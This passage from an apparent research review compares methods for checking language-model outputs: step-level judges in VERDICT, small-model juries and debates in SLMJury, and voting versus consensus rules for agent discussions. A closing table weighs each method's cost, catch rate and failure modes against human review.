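*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) separates the cost of extra candidates from the cost of checking them. Its system answers questions about images one step at a time. At each step, the model proposes three candidate continuations, and three judges score each from 0 to 1. One judge compares the continuation with the image, another checks its logic and a third checks its relevance. The judges and the answering model all run on Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

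Before combining the scores, the system moves each one toward the others:

adjusted score = (m + λ·s) / (1 + λ)

Here s is the judge's own score, m is the average of the other two adjusted scores, and λ sets how much the judge's own score counts relative to m. The system accepts a step if the adjusted scores average above 0.6 and their mean distance from that average is below 0.1. Three scores of 0.7 pass. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same average, but their mean distance from it is still about 0.11 after adjustment, so the step fails. If no candidate step passes, the system takes the one with the best balance of high scores and low disagreement.

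Writing a reasoning step takes 50 to 200 tokens, while scoring one takes 1 to 5. Two extra candidates therefore add 100 to 400 tokens, and nine scores add 9 to 45. The candidates account for about nine-tenths of the added tokens.

The checks take a larger share of the time because each judge reads the image, the question and the earlier steps before it writes a number. The system took 3.8 times as long as the model alone when calls ran one at a time. If three candidates take three times as long as one, the checks account for the remaining 0.8, more than a quarter of the added time.

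Generating the extra candidates takes the most compute, but they improve accuracy little without a check. Choosing among them at random was marginally better than using the model alone. The next table gives average accuracy on six image-reasoning tests. The methods in the last three rows use the same judges and candidates and differ only in how they combine the scores.

| Method | Average accuracy |
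|---|---|
| No check | 66.3% |
| Vote over several complete answers | 64.6% |
| Majority of judges, then highest average score | 67.1% |
| Highest average score | 68.7% |
| Adjusted scores (VERDICT) | 70.2% |

The vote over complete answers did worse than no check at all. Weak judges can also make results worse: when Sinha and colleagues replaced the 7B judges with 2B ones on a spatial reasoning test, choosing by average score did 1.65 points worse than the unchecked model, and VERDICT did 0.44 points worse. The method also can't help when all three judges are confidently wrong, which is a serious risk when they are copies of one model.

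### Juries and debates among small judges

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested single judges, juries and debates on the same eight question sets. They had 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters judge whether solutions by two models were correct. One of those two, Llama 3.1 8B, was also a judge. Each judge received the reference answer, so its task was closer to checking a claim against a source than to judging it without evidence.

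The best single judge, Phi-4, was right on 89.55 percent of 64,824 solutions. The best three-judge jury was right on 89.61 percent, a gain of 0.06 points, or about 39 solutions. The standard error of each score is about 0.12 points, so the gain may well be due to chance. Seven of the ten juries scored below Phi-4 alone, apparently because the top judges share most of their mistakes.

The jury also used much more compute. Phi-4 gave its verdict in at most ten tokens, whereas one member of the best jury could reason for up to 8,192. A jury whose three members all answered in ten tokens scored 89.56 percent, practically the same as Phi-4, but made three times as many calls.

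In the debates, three agents gave verdicts and then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member working alone with the same token limit.

| Debaters | Strongest member alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3 4B | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Three copies of Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 75.6% |
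| Three copies of Llama 3.2 1B | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B | 86.0% | 83.9% |

The two mixed groups each beat their average member by about 1 point, so debate would have appeared to work in a study that used the average as its baseline.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so an agent that is confident but wrong can persuade one that is right. They caution that other debate rules may give different results. Their figures also can't show whether a jury is better than a debate, because the juries were made up of the five strongest judges, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, while the debaters had at most 4 billion.

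Giving one judge more time to think also has mixed results. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 87.2 percent when it could use up to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 71 to 95 percent on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. A comparison with a single model should therefore include both its quick verdict and its verdict after longer thinking.

### Voting and consensus within a discussion

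Consensus acceptance relies on separate answers, but debate research often uses "consensus" in a different sense. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for ending a discussion among three agents running on the same model. Under every rule, the agents read one another's messages before they decided.

Under the consensus rules, the agents work on one shared answer and state whether they agree with it. The discussion ends when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agree, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, the agents talk for three rounds, during which several answers can stay open, and then vote. Each agent may cast one vote, rank the answers or divide 25 points among them.

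The table gives averages for the two kinds of rule with Llama 3 8B. The scores are F1 for SQuAD 2.0 and accuracy for the other tests.

| Test | One agent, reasoning in steps | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
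| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. The recommendation for voting is based almost entirely on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR, since voting and consensus practically tied on StrategyQA. The lead for consensus on knowledge tasks is about as large as the variation between runs. The voting averages exclude approval voting, in which an agent can vote for any number of answers, because 59 percent of the discussions that used it ended without a decision.

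Voting took 3.38 rounds on average, or about ten messages, and consensus took 1.42 rounds, or about four messages, while the single agent gave one answer. Voting took longer largely because the agents had to talk for three rounds before they voted. That requirement may also have lowered the accuracy of the voting rules, because accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly as the agents talked for longer.

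Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the text supplied. Consensus did better than voting on these, and stricter consensus did better still, although voting did better on the answerable questions. When an error would be serious, this difference matters more than the averages. If the source doesn't give a dose, for example, a rule that more readily returns no answer is safer.

Making agents work more independently also improved accuracy on StrategyQA. Having each agent draft its own answer before any discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Letting agents read one another's answers without exchanging messages raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules.

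### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked together

The best jury in SLMJury scored 89.6 percent, marking mostly short answers with the solution provided. VeriHarness with Flash averaged 53.4, but it had to find errors in long documents without a solution, so the gap doesn't show that the jury is a better check. The models' ranking also depends on the test. Flash scored higher than Opus on the banking, law and consulting tasks (48.1 to 35.8) but lower on another set of office tasks (30.9 to 42.8).

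Comparing gains instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. A model that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points. The same method can also have opposite effects on different tests. Voting over repeated attempts raised PaLM's accuracy on school mathematics by 18 points but lowered accuracy on the image tests by 1.7. A point can even mean different things within one average. VeriHarness's average combines the share of tasks completed on one benchmark with the share of a marking scheme satisfied on another.

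Catch rates and false-reject rates carry over from one setting to another somewhat better than accuracy does, because they don't depend directly on how many outputs are wrong. But they still depend on what kinds of errors occur. For example, a verifier that catches nine in ten fabricated references may miss most wrong doses.

### The methods side by side

Zhang et al., Laddha et al., Kaesberg et al. and Sinha et al. each compare some of the methods, but none tests agreement, panels and debate together while weighting errors by their cost. The table below therefore combines results from different tasks and doesn't rank the methods.

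A dagger (†) marks a cell whose figures come from one study. A double dagger (‡) marks a cell based only on reasoning or assumed figures. The figures for references come from *HALLMARK*, whose results for its developers' own lookup tool are probably optimistic. The figures for long tasks come from Zhang and colleagues, and the token counts for debate come from Fan and colleagues.

| Method | Extra calls | Measured cost | What it catches | How it fails | Stakes it suits |
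|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | Nothing | Nothing | Every error passes | Errors that cost less than a check ‡ |
| Agreement | One or more further attempts | About $8 to compare ten long outputs, plus the attempts † | Random slips | Agents share errors: 34% of claims that ten attempts agreed on were wrong † | Low, or as a first filter |
| One verifier | One | $0.17 to $5.00 per 1,000 references † | 48 to 92% of bad references † | False alarms outnumber real ones when errors are rare | Low to middle ‡ |
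| Panel | One per member | Three times the calls for 0.06 points † | Errors that only some members miss | Members share blind spots | High, if members use different evidence ‡ |
| Debate | About 4 to 10 messages among three agents † | 4 to 6 times the tokens of one answer † | Errors that one agent can expose with a better argument | Agents abandon right answers | Disputes that narrow to a checkable point ‡ |
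| Tool-based check | None for a simple lookup, many for a long document | Almost nothing per reference †; $1.44 to $3.92 per long task, without the attempts † | 82% of bad references by lookup, 99% with a model for unclear cases † | The source is outdated or incomplete, or the verifier checks the wrong step | Any, if a reliable source exists ‡ |
| Human review | None, but a person's time | $20 per claim, assumed ‡ | Whatever the reviewer has the time and evidence to notice ‡ | Fatigue, or too little information ‡ | Highest, and judgments about values ‡ |

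Human review has the least evidence behind it of the methods compared, although the dose may depend on it most. A reviewer who charges $20 and catches 80 percent of wrong doses would match the catch rate assumed for the five-cent verifier at 400 times the price. The reviewer would be worth paying only if they caught errors that the verifier misses, so a team should measure how much the errors caught by each overlap, as well as how often each is right.
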